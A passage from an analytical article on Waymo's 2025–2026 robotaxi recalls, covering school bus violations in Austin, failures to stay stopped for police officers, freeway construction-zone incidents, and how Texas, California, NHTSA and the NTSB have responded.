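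If it's true, it is fairly strong evidence for Austin. The city's schools were probably open for about 20 weeks between 25 March and the query, counting the autumn term up to early November. At one violation a week, Waymo would have had about 20 citations in that time. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, 20 weeks without a citation suggests that the true rate is now below about one every seven weeks, assuming the district's cameras and reviewers kept working as before.

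Citation counts can miss violations, though. Austin's two-stage review takes time, so violations from the most recent weeks could be missing. Elsewhere, many buses have no stop-arm cameras, so a Waymo car can pass one without anybody citing it. NHTSA asked Waymo for alleged violations as well as citations, and Waymo could have told reporters how many of those it had received since March, but it gave them only the number of citations.

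Bus drivers may have helped too. In Atlanta, the school district told its drivers to make sure a driverless car had stopped completely before they opened the bus doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This is a sensible precaution, but it means the bus driver now helps protect children from the car. It could also reduce dangerous incidents without any change to Waymo's software.

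Waymo's statement is therefore good evidence that its cars now break the law less often where there are cameras, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the country. It also doesn't show which change caused the improvement, which could have come from better recognition of the lights, a different procedure for remote helpers, or routes that avoid bus stops.

### Staying stopped for a police officer

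On 20 November 2026, two weeks after NHTSA opened the query, Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One of them seems very similar to the school bus problem.

A Waymo car could stop for a police officer directing traffic by hand but then fail to stay stopped. NHTSA's notice warns that the car might enter an intersection without permission, raising the risk of a crash. The recall covers cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems whose software predates an update of 17 September 2026, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news item on the notice.

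In both recalls, the car stops as instructed and then moves before it should. The causes may differ. Waymo traced the school bus fault partly to software that ranked moving above waiting, but the notice on hand signals describes the car's behavior without giving a cause.

A plausible explanation unrelated to ranking is that Waymo's software relied too heavily on what the cameras saw at any given moment. A school bus keeps its lights flashing and its stop arm out for as long as drivers have to wait, but an officer may hold up a hand for two seconds and then turn to face other traffic. A driver has to remember the gesture and stay put until the officer waves them on, whereas such software might treat the lowered hand as permission to go. A fix would need to give the car a better memory of the instruction, which would do little for a bus whose signals are still on.

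But if the car moved because the green light or the traffic behind it outweighed the officer's signal, the fault would be much more like the school bus one. Waymo would then have corrected the ranking for buses in 2025 but left a similar weakness for police officers. Fixing one kind of stop signal at a time would be worrying, since there are other temporary instructions to stop, such as a crossing guard's sign. Waymo's full recall report should help decide between these explanations, if it is as detailed as the school bus report.

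Waymo again repaired the cars before it filed the recall. About nine weeks passed between the September update and the announcement, compared with about three weeks for the school bus recall. Police departments and the public therefore learned of the defect two months late, although the delay left no cars running the old software if Waymo had finished installing the new version by then.

### Floods and freeways

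Waymo's other 2026 recalls show how quickly it can act, and how little outside checking there is before a fix goes into service.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, with weather-related controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later it decided on a recall, although it hadn't yet developed a final remedy. Koopman had suggested this kind of restriction for school buses, so Waymo's refusal to pause in Austin seems to reflect a judgment about risk more than a technical limit.

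The freeway case is closer to the recall query. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026)). It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, and the second November recall was for these incidents.

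Twice within a year, Waymo told NHTSA that it had a remedy, kept its cars in the same conditions or returned them to those conditions, and then had similar incidents. The later school bus violations and freeway incidents may have involved different faults from the earlier ones, but either way, Waymo's own testing didn't catch the problem. NHTSA doesn't normally test a recall remedy before a manufacturer uses it, so the first independent test of the software was on public roads.

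### What Texas and California can do

Within days of the freeway incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of repeated entries into active construction zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November. The two recalls followed two days later.

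Texas doesn't let local governments regulate automated cars, so Austin ISD could only ask Waymo to stay off the road between 7 and 9 in the morning. Neither the school district nor the city could order it to, though they could fine it about $300 per violation.

Texas now has more power over driverless cars. Under Senate Bill 2807, which the state passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the Texas DMV to run them commercially, and the department can suspend or restrict that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. The requirement took effect in late May 2026, two months after the last known school bus violation in Austin. If violations resume, the district can take its evidence to the DMV. This partly addresses Koopman's complaint that Waymo had faced no visible consequence from the state.

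California has also changed its rules on citations. Police there used to have no good way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let them issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must report to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine and serves mainly as a record, which the DMV can use to restrict or suspend a permit when notices pile up.

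The change also makes Waymo's statement about citations harder to interpret. A California officer who sees a Waymo car pass a school bus would now issue one of these notices, and it isn't clear whether Waymo would count it as a citation.

California's approach seems better suited to robotaxis than larger fines, because losing access to freeways makes many trips slower and some impractical. A ban can also be narrow. California barred the cars only from freeways, and Texas could in principle bar them from streets with school bus stops at certain hours.

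The drawback is that a regulator has to decide quickly and with incomplete evidence. California's DMV acted after incidents that had injured nobody, and Waymo could object that people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway may now drive themselves. That objection is reasonable against a long ban, but weaker against one that lasts until the company can show that its second fix works better than the first.

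### When the NTSB will finish

The NTSB has published little since March. A week after the preliminary findings came out, Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) described both investigations as open. In September the NTSB's page on the Austin case still had the same text, with no probable cause, no date for a final report and no mention of the 25 March violation.

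Under the agency's general target, both final reports would come out between January 2027 and January 2028. If the two Waymo investigations take as long as the Tempe one did, the Board would vote on them in about September 2027. The Austin report may take longer than the Santa Monica one because investigators are examining a series of violations across several software versions, and they added another case after they started.

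NHTSA may therefore answer its narrower question first. Its target for the recall query is July 2027, and its separate evaluation of the Santa Monica collision is already overdue. If NHTSA publishes the causes of the later school bus incidents by then, the NTSB could use them in its own analysis. But given how long PE25013 took, neither agency is likely to explain why the cars kept passing school buses in Austin before another school year starts there.
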